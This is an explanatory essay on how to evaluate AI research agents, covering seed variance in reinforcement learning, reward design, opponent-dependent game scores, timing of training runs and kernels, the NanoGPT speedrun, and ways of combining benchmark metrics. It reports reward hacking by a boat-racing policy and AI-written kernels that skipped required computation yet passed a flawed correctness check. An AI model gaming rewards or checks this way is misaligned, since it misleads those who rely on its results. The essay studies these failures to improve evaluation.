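Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that average reward over a few seeds can mislead. They trained the same algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, and changed only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages looked like those of two different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, and most would show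 a smaller difference. But a researcher who compares two methods with five seeds each sees only one split and can't tell whether it is an unlucky one. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Differences in code affected results as much as the seeds did. Three public implementations of TRPO, using networks of the same size, earned average rewards of 205, 834 and 1,939 on HalfCheetah. Giving PPO a larger network lowered its average reward from 2,201 to −1,180.

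In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how far such variation had distorted published comparisons. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate typical papers, most of which had used three or five runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, became reliable only at about 50 to 100 runs. Detecting that one algorithm was 25% better than another took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% advantage took 100.

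Papers also differed in which score they reported. Most averaged the results at the end of training, but some took the highest score reached during training. This was part of the reason the CURL algorithm seemed to beat an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER did far better than CURL's published result. On another set of 16 games, they estimated the chance that a newer method would beat the older one it claimed to improve on, averaged over the games. For several published improvements, the chance was only 50 to 70%, where 50% means that neither method is more likely to win.

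They recommended confidence intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 200, the ordinary mean is 35, although seven of the eight scores are below 17. The interquartile mean is 13.5. Jordan and colleagues point out that anyone who needs an algorithm to work reliably should care about the lowest-scoring runs, which the interquartile mean drops. In this example, it would still be 13.5 if the lowest score were −1,000 instead of 0.

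#### Current practice

Researchers now know much more about this problem, but their practices vary widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with confidence intervals as its main metric. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 training seeds for each variant of its method, while SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark*, from early 2026, averages only four. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much each extra seed helped before choosing ten. The confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that.

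Repeated training runs are least common where training is most expensive. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found repeated runs in 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the other 27.

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the size of the gain. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, each method needs about

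n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ Δ²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for the training of language models, with figures that correspond to a σ of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Few researchers can afford 99, so they often can't confirm small gains at all.

Preset seeds, like those in MLGym-Bench, make a score easier to reproduce, but a research agent that keeps adjusting its code against the same seeds may find settings that suit those seeds in particular. Checking for this requires retraining both the baseline and the final version with new seeds.

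### What the reward leaves out

Even a precise average return measures only what the designer chose to reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing ability and added the game to an internal benchmark. The trained policy circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

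Rewards for intermediate steps, called *shaping* rewards, often make learning easier. DeepMind (2020) notes that they can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In the simplest potential-based scheme, which has no discounting, the designer gives every position a value and rewards the change in value at each step. If a boat gains 10 points by moving forward, it loses 10 by going back, so it earns nothing overall when it returns to where it started.

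The circling boat is an example of a badly chosen reward, not a bad research metric. The designer mistakenly treated points as a stand-in for racing, but the boat's high score is still good evidence about which algorithm best maximizes a given reward. A research metric fails when someone treats a high return as a sign of a better algorithm or a new idea. For instance, Mountain Car's reward matches its goal well, but a research agent can still reach 96 by trying learning rates until one works, which teaches researchers little. In OpenAI's case, the first mistake led to the second, since a benchmark that used points to measure racing ability would have ranked the circling boat above one that finished.

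In MLGym-Bench, a research agent can legitimately add a shaping reward during training, such as a reward for speed in Mountain Car, because the script still scores the policy by the original reward. Interfering with the scoring itself would not be legitimate, and this behavior could spread to new research agents if developers train them on high-scoring runs, as Cai and colleagues did.

The simplest protection is to measure the goal separately. Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, the instructions for a robotics benchmark called Meta-World, tells researchers to report how often the robot completes its task rather than how much reward it collects. Tomilin and colleagues report return and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and count a policy as safe only if its cost stays below 25. For Mountain Car, the share of episodes in which the car reached the top would show which explanation of the baseline's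 33.8 is right.

### Scores that depend on the opponent

In a two-player game, a strategy's score depends on the opponent's strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose two players repeat this for ten rounds. One strategy is to defect every time. Another is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table shows each strategy's total points against two opponents.

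| Strategy | Against a player who always cooperates | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

Constant defection easily beats the cooperator, but against tit-for-tat it earns less than half as much as cooperation would. Which strategy has the higher average therefore depends on the mix of opponents chosen for the test. If a fraction p of the opponents always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, constant defection averages 14 + 36p points and tit-for-tat averages 30, so defection scores higher when p is above 4/9. Runestone Academy's *Results* gives a similar example with one cooperator, one defector and one tit-for-tat player. The defector leads with 3.33 points a round, but it would lose its advantage if the cooperators died out.

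In MLGym-Bench's version, the strategy plays 20 rounds against a single opponent that mixes random moves with replies to the previous round. The research agent may read the opponent's code, so the task tests how well a model can understand and exploit a particular program, as Nathani and colleagues acknowledge. Because the opponent's moves depend on at most the previous round, standard methods could calculate the best possible strategy exactly. Three of the five models had best attempts between 2.629 and 2.632, which suggests that they were close to the best possible score. Differences this small are weak evidence of how the models compare. Llama 3.1 had the highest-scoring attempt of the five models but the lowest-scoring final submission, although the two scores were only 0.07 apart.

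*Colonel Blotto* is worse still, because its strategies may have no order. Two players divide their troops among battlefields, the larger force wins each field, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. With six troops each and three fields, 3-3-0 beats 2-2-2 by winning the first two fields, 4-1-1 beats 3-3-0 by winning the first and third, and 2-2-2 beats 4-1-1 by winning the second and third. Which of the three scores highest therefore depends on which opponents are most common.

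A wider range of opponents makes the score more informative. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies won standard tournaments against the whole collection. This is much better evidence than a win against one program, but a fair test of general skill would also include opponents that the strategies had not met in training. Nathani and colleagues plan to add tasks with hidden opponents in a round-robin tournament. For a game like Blotto, where one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers can also calculate how much a strategy would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of opponents.

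### From a higher return to a finding

If the gain persists with new seeds, a higher average return shows that the new code produces policies that collect more reward in the environment and against the opponent tested. That can be all an engineer needs. Showing that one algorithm is better than another takes more evidence, starting with results from more environments. The table gives average returns from Henderson and colleagues' comparison of four algorithms, with the ranks of the two algorithms that differed most.

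| Environment | DDPG | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (first) | 1,255 (last) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (last) | 2,965 (first) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (last) | 3,072 (first) |
| Swimmer | 31 (last) | 214 (first) |

A research agent that worked only on HalfCheetah would have chosen DDPG, which was the worst of the four algorithms in every other environment. Running more seeds on HalfCheetah would not have revealed its weakness elsewhere, because DDPG really did outperform TRPO on that task.

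Both methods in the comparison also need equal tuning. A research agent may try 40 settings for its new method and compare the best one with a baseline that nobody has tuned. If the baseline had also received 40 trials, the gap might disappear. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) tells researchers to tune baselines by the same procedure as their own method and to report how they did it. Tomilin and colleagues tuned every method they tested, and no method was best on all tasks.

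These checks are practical for small tasks. The baseline code for MLGym-Bench's control tasks runs in about 15 minutes, so testing two methods in five similar environments with 20 seeds each would take 200 runs, or 50 hours on one machine. Tuning both methods equally would take more time. For larger tasks, Jordan and colleagues argue that rigorous comparison often takes too much computation. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each in 14 simple environments to learn the true averages, and found that the usual confidence intervals could be unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds.

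Their more basic objection is that a benchmark can show whether an algorithm worked but not why. They surveyed reinforcement learning papers from a leading 2022 conference. Of the papers with experiments, 91% compared performance, but only about 35% of all the papers surveyed included experiments designed to understand an algorithm. Such experiments can be small, because a researcher can choose a question that fits the budget.

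Suppose a research agent raises the return on Mountain Car from 34 to 96 by changing the learning rate, the network size and the amount of random exploration. It then runs an ablation, undoing the changes one at a time with 20 new seeds for each, and the return collapses only when it removes the extra exploration. This suggests that the baseline failed because many of its policies never reached the top of the hill and learned to stand still. The agent can check this by counting how many policies reached the top early in training. It can also predict that extra exploration will help much less if the car earns a small reward for each gain in height.

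## Wall-clock time

The last of the 13 tasks in MLGym-Bench, *3-SAT*, has a metric that looks much closer to its goal. In this task, a program has to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every condition in a long formula. The research agent writes the rule by which the program picks the next variable to try. The scoring script then measures *wall-clock time*, the number of seconds the program takes from start to finish on a fixed set of formulas. A short time is valuable in itself to anyone who pays for computing, unlike a caption's overlap with a reference. But a newer machine can shorten the time as easily as a better method can.

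### Four meanings of "faster"

| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Running time on fixed inputs | Seconds to solve a set of 3-SAT formulas | Speed on other or larger inputs |
| Time to a target quality | Seconds of training until a language model's loss reaches 3.28 | Whether the method still helps in a longer run |
| Operation count | Training steps needed to reach that loss | How long each step takes |
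| Asymptotic complexity | Growth of the running time with the number of variables n, such as 2ⁿ | Speed at any particular size |

Training time means little without a target, because anyone can shorten a run by stopping early and accepting a worse model.

An operation count is easier to reproduce than a time, but it ignores how long each operation takes. Suppose a training script needs 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or 100 seconds. An agent finds a method that needs 20% fewer steps, but each step takes 30% longer. Training now takes 800 × 0.13 = 104 seconds, which is 4% longer. The method would be accepted in a contest scored by steps but rejected in one scored by seconds. Either decision can be reasonable, since the slowdown may just come from inefficient code. If an engineer later reduces it from 30% to 10%, training will take 88 seconds.

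Asymptotic complexity describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. Suppose one algorithm needs 1,000n operations for an input of size n, and another needs n². The second is ten times as fast at n = 100 but a thousand times slower at n = 1,000,000. It would score better on a benchmark with small inputs, although the first algorithm's operation count grows more slowly.

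### Machines, warm-up and caches

The machine can affect a timing more than the research does. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) is a student's account of setting a record in the NanoGPT speedrun contest. The official time to beat was about 81.8 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 processors, but nearly identical code took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with eight of the same processors. That difference is about seven times the 0.6-second improvement that earned the record.

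Software versions also affect wall-clock time. One early record in the contest came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the library that runs the training code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) left that record out when it turned the others into tasks for agents. The contest's code repository, *modded nanogpt*, offers a software package that fixes the versions of the main supporting programs, so entrants can at least rule out version differences.

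A program's first run is often its slowest. PyTorch can compile a training script into faster code, but this adds about seven minutes to the first run, while the training itself now takes less than a minute and a half. Compilation can also happen during training. The student and two classmates tried training on short stretches of text first and longer ones later, which made the early steps faster and should have saved about three seconds. But each change of length triggered a new compilation, and together these took more time than the faster steps saved.

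A program that runs twice on the same input may be faster the second time, because the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*. Whether to clear the cache between runs depends on how people will use the program. Timing is also easy to get wrong on graphics processors, because the main processor sends them work and continues without waiting for the result. A timer that stops at that point measures only how long it took to send the work.

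These details matter most for *kernels*, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor, often in well under a millisecond. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels, and reported very large speed-ups over standard code. Outside programmers soon found that some of the fastest kernels did not do the required computation. A memory flaw in the evaluation code had let them pass the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the problem, tightened its evaluation code and began revising its results.

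Selecting for speed makes this kind of error more likely to reach the top of the list. A kernel that skips required computation can be faster than any correct one. If a search produces thousands of candidates and a few broken ones pass the check, the fastest candidate will probably be one of those.

Real speed-ups remain under better measurement. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR repaired KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. It removed or changed weak tasks and replaced the default timing code with a standard routine that warms up the kernel and clears the cache between runs. METR concluded that the original tests, which cost less than a dollar per problem, showed only a small fraction of what the models could do.

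### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a language model with 124 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its validation loss reaches 3.28. All official times come from the same type of machine, which has eight H100 processors. Under the rules in *modded nanogpt*, entrants may change the model's design, the optimizer and the batch size, but not the text used for training and validation. They must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Without this rule, an entrant could cut training slightly too short and submit only a lucky run that reached the target.

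The student's record from May 2026 is an example of an entry with fewer but slower steps. The change, about 15 lines of code, lets each part of the model's attention mechanism subtract information that the model already gets from elsewhere. The table gives averages over ten runs on the team's development machine.

| Version | Scheduled steps | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous code | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
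| Previous code, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 (misses the target) |
| New method | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the extra work in each step added 1.09 seconds in total, for a net gain of 0.55 seconds. That is more than seven times its standard error, so the gain on this machine is almost certainly real. The average loss is about four standard errors below the target.

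Official times don't reproduce exactly, so the maintainers credit only the difference between old and new code on the same machine. METR (2026) gives an example from an agent study published in July. The official record was 86.10 seconds, but an entrant who reran it got 86.74. The entrant's changes cut that to 86.22, a gain of 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58, a time that no run in the comparison produced. This running total of differences is a sensible way to record progress but a poor guide to how long the code will take on any given machine.

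The rules have also changed. In February 2025 the organisers timed the 21st record again under new rules, and its time rose by almost four seconds, from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up. According to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist, automated research by the company Recursive cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

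### How agents have done

The contest's history provides ready-made tests for agents, because each record has public code and a known time. Zhao and colleagues made 19 tasks from the early records. An agent received the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next, sometimes with hints about what the human entrant had changed. Its score was the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovered:

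(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − next record)

If the old record is 200 seconds, the next record is 180 and the agent reaches 190, the score is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on their own machines, which avoided comparing times from different hardware.

In 2025, agents using models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less than 20% of the speed-up on average without hints. With hints, the best recovered about 40 to 46%. Agents did worse when they had to build on their own earlier code. One recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

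Newer agents have made real improvements on the contest record. In METR's July study, six models started from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for the model and its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, also seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR reran the final code many times. METR estimated very roughly that a 1% gain costs $2,500 in human labour, so the agents were not yet cost-effective by comparison, although part of their cost came from an inefficient set-up.

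The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and thought roughly 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by measuring how long each part of a training step took. The maintainer rejected others as brittle, including one that froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The work was "mostly fiddling with knobs", which the maintainer thought less useful for other models.

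Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports much larger gains on the contest's optimizer track. This track counts training steps and sets no time limit, so slow steps don't count against a method. Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access, starting from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, compared with the human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap, and Opus 5 closed 54%. To count as a record, a script had to average a loss below 3.27859 over eight runs with seeds that the agent couldn't change. A script would pass that test by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts.

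None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the strongest did better because they experimented more carefully. They retested borderline results and, after adding a change, repeated their ablations and removed anything that no longer helped. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that tested originality more directly. In one phase, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and the agents could not improve on the baseline.

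The starting point has a large effect on such results. Prime Intellect cites another benchmark, from the company Intology, on which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. An old starting point can make agents look better than they are. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some that people had found after that record.

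### Is a speedrun record scientific progress?

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) argue that a faster speedrun time is itself scientific progress. In their view, most benchmarks ask models to solve problems that people have already solved, so a high score adds nothing to the field. They propose benchmarks whose goals are also goals of science, so that "progress on the benchmark is progress on the science". Their example is the speedrun, which has no answer key or obvious ceiling, and where a new record leaves behind code that anyone can use.

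They then had OpenAI's o3 model search for a faster script, testing about 900 programs. The best took 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Jin and colleagues round this improvement to three seconds, or about 1.4%. The main change was to store the large matrices that Muon updates in *bfloat16*, a number format that uses 16 bits instead of 32.

This was useful engineering, but the record is still a proxy, though a closer one than a score on solved problems. People care how long it takes to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 because the methods might make larger models cheaper to train, not because they need another model like it. Jin and colleagues report the gain only for the contest's model, and there is reason to doubt that it would carry over unchanged. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so an update smaller than about 0.2% of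 a parameter's value can disappear in rounding. Long training runs usually end with very small updates, so the lost precision could matter more there than in a three-minute run.

The best evidence for their position is that Muon went from the speedrun into Kimi K2. In April, METR (2026) examined all 77 records to date and noted that GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, also uses Muon. METR gives no example of any other speedrun invention being used at that scale. Others may have been adopted without public notice, since companies often keep their training methods secret.

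Much more of the traffic went the other way. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Contribution to the 31-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total. One NanoGPT speedrun record made training 30% faster, mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. The tool's developers had made the advance, and the record showed that it worked in the speedrun. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, set after entrants had caught up with published research. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, from October 2025, says that many of the recent improvements had not appeared outside the contest's repository. So some of the later records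 probably added something new, whether or not it works in larger models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four fairly shallow but similar to recent human entries. One of these agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. This discovery taught entrants something about their own experiments, regardless of any time it saved.

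Methods that would help in a longer run can also fail in the speedrun. The student's team tried several optimizers that average information over many steps. One of them, AdEMAMix, has a memory of tens of thousands of steps, but the contest run lasts about 1,500, so its failure there is almost no evidence of how it would do in a large model.

Jin and colleagues are right that a record can be a scientific contribution. Muon was one, but only the larger training runs showed how important it was. The contest's second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92, would be a good first check because it takes less compute than a large run. A method that helps on both tracks is a better candidate for a large run than one that only saves two seconds on the first.

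### 3-SAT and the growth of running time

In the speedrun, a faster time can at least be a sign that the method is useful elsewhere, but for 3-SAT, one of the largest advances ever made would not improve the time.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each offering three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving it means finding out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and an exhaustive search may have to try them all. Other algorithms have much better guarantees. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the problem, listed the best known growth rate as about 1.307ⁿ in August 2026.

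The best attempt in MLGym-Bench cut the solving time by about 16%. That could help someone who solves many similar formulas. But if a program's running time grows as 1.307ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, a 16% cut is too small to let it handle one more variable in the same time. The agent is also scored only on the formulas in the test, and a rule that suits them may be slower on others.

Theorists ask whether the exponential growth is avoidable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that it is not. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Improvements such as 1.307ⁿ make c smaller, but if they are right, no algorithm could reduce it to zero.

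In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n)

The exponent grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

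The improvement appears only for enormous inputs. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables. It falls to 0.13n only when n reaches 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

The actual algorithm starts to help even later. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the algorithm's parameters to calculate when it stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that achieves the bound above, this happens only when the number of variables and clauses reaches at least 2^131,071. No computer could store such a formula. On any input that fits in memory, the algorithm tries every assignment, which can be about 10^30 assignments for 100 variables. MLGym-Bench's timing would rank it far below the ordinary baseline. Szeider's calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's algorithm.

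The result is still just as important to theorists, because they had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. For example, it implied that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. That argument no longer works, and researchers have to reconsider which of these problems are hard. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, which guarantee worse running times but make it easier to understand why the hypothesis fails.

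## Combining different metrics into one score

An agent that completes MLGym-Bench gets 13 scores, on scales that include accuracy, loss, points and seconds. Higher is better for eleven of them and lower for the other two. Accuracy can't exceed 1 and running time can't fall below zero, but some rewards have no obvious limit. To say which agent is best overall, evaluators have to combine the 13 scores into one.

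Averaging the raw scores doesn't work because the tasks use different scales. On Mountain Car, o1-preview's best attempt beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 60 points. On CIFAR-10, no agent can beat another by more than 1, so Mountain Car would almost entirely determine the average. Writing CIFAR-10 accuracy as a percentage would multiply its weight by 100 without changing any result. Averaging ranks removes the units but also discards the size of each gap. In Battle of the Sexes, three models scored 1.444, 1.443 and 1.442, but they would be ranked first, second and third just as if the gaps were large.

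### Performance profiles

Nathani and colleagues instead adapted *performance profiles* from Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*. For each problem, Dolan and Moré divide a program's running time by the best time that any program achieved:

r = own time ÷ best time

The fastest program on a problem has a ratio of r = 1, and a program that takes twice as long has r = 2. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of problems on which a program's ratio is at most τ. If a program has ratios of 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 on four problems, then ρ(1) is 25%, ρ(2) is 50% and ρ(4) is 75%. The curve shows how often a program is fastest and how far behind it is when it isn't. One odd result among n problems can move the curve by at most 1/n at any point.

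A curve isn't a ranking, so Nathani and colleagues use the area under the profile, or *AUP*. They turn the ratio upside down for metrics where higher is better, and draw the curve against log₁₀ r. A task with a log ratio of 0.3 adds nothing to the curve until τ reaches 0.3, so it costs the agent 0.3 ÷ 13 of area. The whole calculation therefore reduces to

AUP = constant − average of log₁₀ r

with the same constant for every agent. The published results fit this formula. The average log ratio for best attempts was 0.049 for o1-preview and 0.198 for GPT-4o, and their AUPs were 1.150 and 1.000.

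The area is less robust than the curve because one very bad ratio can strongly affect an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with an area of 1.142, and more than half of its shortfall came from Mountain Car, where it scored 36 and o1-preview scored 96. A score of 47 there would have put Claude first overall.

Ratios also need a meaningful zero, and Colonel Blotto's rewards don't have one. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the game unchanged, but the ratio between Claude's 0.576 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.249 would drop from 2.3 to 1.3. This change alone would move Gemini, which came third overall with 1.140, ahead of Claude. Scoring the language-modelling task by perplexity instead of loss would also put Gemini ahead, although the two metrics always rank models in the same order on that task.

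A combined score needs a separate rule for failures. Dolan and Moré warn that any penalty for a failed run is a subjective choice. In MLGym-Bench, an agent that doesn't beat the baseline gets 1.05 times the baseline's ratio, however badly it did. The captions from o1-preview scored 0.135, less than half the baseline's 0.279, but under this rule its ratio was 1.12 instead of 2.21.

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, showed that performance profiles can also mislead about any program except the best. In their example, three programs solve five problems. Program C is within a factor of 2 of the best time on three problems, and program B on only two. If program A, the strongest, is removed, B is within a factor of 2 on all five and C still on only three. The area under the curve, with ratios on a logarithmic scale, avoids this reversal because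 removing A changes the average log ratios of B and C by the same amount.

### Fixed reference points

Other benchmarks compare each score with a fixed number, so the result doesn't depend on which other agents took part. Kampa and colleagues average the relative improvement over the baseline, (score − baseline) ÷ baseline, with the sign reversed where lower is better. A loss can improve by at most 100%, while a reward that rises from 1 to 10 improves by 900%. On Colonel Blotto, the baseline is −0.248, so the formula would give every improvement a negative value.

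Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took the code of five recent papers, removed each paper's new method and asked agents to do as well without it. They score the result as

normalized performance = agent's score ÷ paper's score

A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the paper. Agents also get credit for the code they started with. If the supplied baseline scores 90 and the paper's method scores 95, an agent that changes nothing gets about 0.95.

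Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, fix this by subtracting the baseline first. Their seven tasks come from competitions at machine learning conferences, so each has a top human entry:

gap closed = (agent − baseline) ÷ (top human − baseline) × 100%

On this scale, an unchanged baseline scores 0 and the top human scores 100. Accuracy and error rate give the same score, because switching between them reverses the sign of both the model's difference from the baseline and the top human's. But if the top human barely beat the baseline, dividing by that small gap magnifies every difference. Scores also have no lower limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best or joint best of five models on four of the seven tasks, but it had the lowest average because of a single score of −94.7.

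METR's RE-Bench, another set of seven research tasks, uses the same arithmetic, scoring the starting solution as 0 and a reference solution as 1. A score of 1 means the agent matched one particular solution. If the author of that solution had spent another week improving it, every agent that beat the starting solution would have a lower score.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) limits the damage from one disastrous result by keeping every score between 0 and 1, with the best baseline at 0.5. For metrics without a ceiling, *JANUS* (2026) gives the formula as

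score = max(0, 2σ(x) − 1), with x = ln 3 × (agent − worst baseline) ÷ (best baseline − worst baseline)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. An agent that gets twice as far above the worst baseline as the best baseline did scores 0.8, and one that gets three times as far scores 0.93, so each further gain counts for less. Most tasks test a method in several settings, and the benchmark multiplies the scores together and takes the root (a geometric mean). A method that scores 0 in one setting therefore scores 0 for the whole task.

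AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from published papers, gives more weight to gains near a perfect score. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains that it uses the logarithm of the distance from a perfect score, so cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% counts as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. A perfect score therefore becomes infinite. In *AIRA_2* (2026), one run reached 100% accuracy on a task about what pronouns refer to, which made the agent's average for that task infinite. The paper notes that perfect results usually come from unfair solutions.

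### Medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) avoids most of the arithmetic of combining different metrics by comparing agents with the people who entered 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent earns at least a bronze medal if its score would have placed it in the top 40% of a competition with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 of one with 250 to 999, or the top 10% of a larger one. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

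Awarding medals by rank on a human leaderboard works for any metric, and the human results show how hard each task was. But the standard for a medal varies between competitions. Bronze requires 96th place or better among 240 teams (the top 40%) but 100th or better among 900 (the top 11%). First place counts no more than bronze, and a large improvement that stops just short of the threshold counts for nothing. Where hundreds of teams have nearly identical scores, a gain in the fourth decimal place can earn a medal. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* also reports HumanRank, a continuous score for the agent's position on the leaderboard. This removes the threshold, but tiny gains can still move an agent up many places when scores are nearly identical.

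Pass-or-fail rules can change results a great deal. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applied different rules to stored results from agent benchmarks and found that requiring an agent to pass every check on a task can give a success rate near zero even when the agent passes many of them. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 60 checks will pass all of them only about 5% of the time.

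### Two worked examples

Suppose an agent raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. Its accuracy has grown by 5.6% (95/90), while its error rate has halved, from 10% to 5%. MLGym-Bench builds its performance profiles on ratios of accuracies, while *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark of Kaggle-style tasks, builds them on ratios of errors. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the gain is 0.023 by the first method and 0.301 by the second, about 13 times as much.

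With two tasks, the way their metrics are combined can decide which agent wins. Suppose the first task is to classify images, with a baseline accuracy of 90% and a best human result of 96%. The second is to speed up a program that takes 100 seconds, and the best human result is 50 seconds. Agent A reaches 95% accuracy and cuts the running time to 90 seconds. Agent B reaches 91% accuracy and cuts the running time to 75 seconds.

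| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log ratio to the better agent, using accuracy (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.009 | B |
| The same, using error rate (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.128 | A |
| Average ratio to the best human result | 0.77 | 0.81 | B |
| Average share of the gap closed | 52% | 33% | A |
| Medals, with thresholds at 94% and 80 seconds | 1 | 1 | Tie |

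In the third row, the time ratio is the human's time divided by the agent's, so that higher is better. All five results are valid. A is better at one task and B at the other, so the winner depends on how much accuracy is worth a second of running time.

### What a combined score assumes

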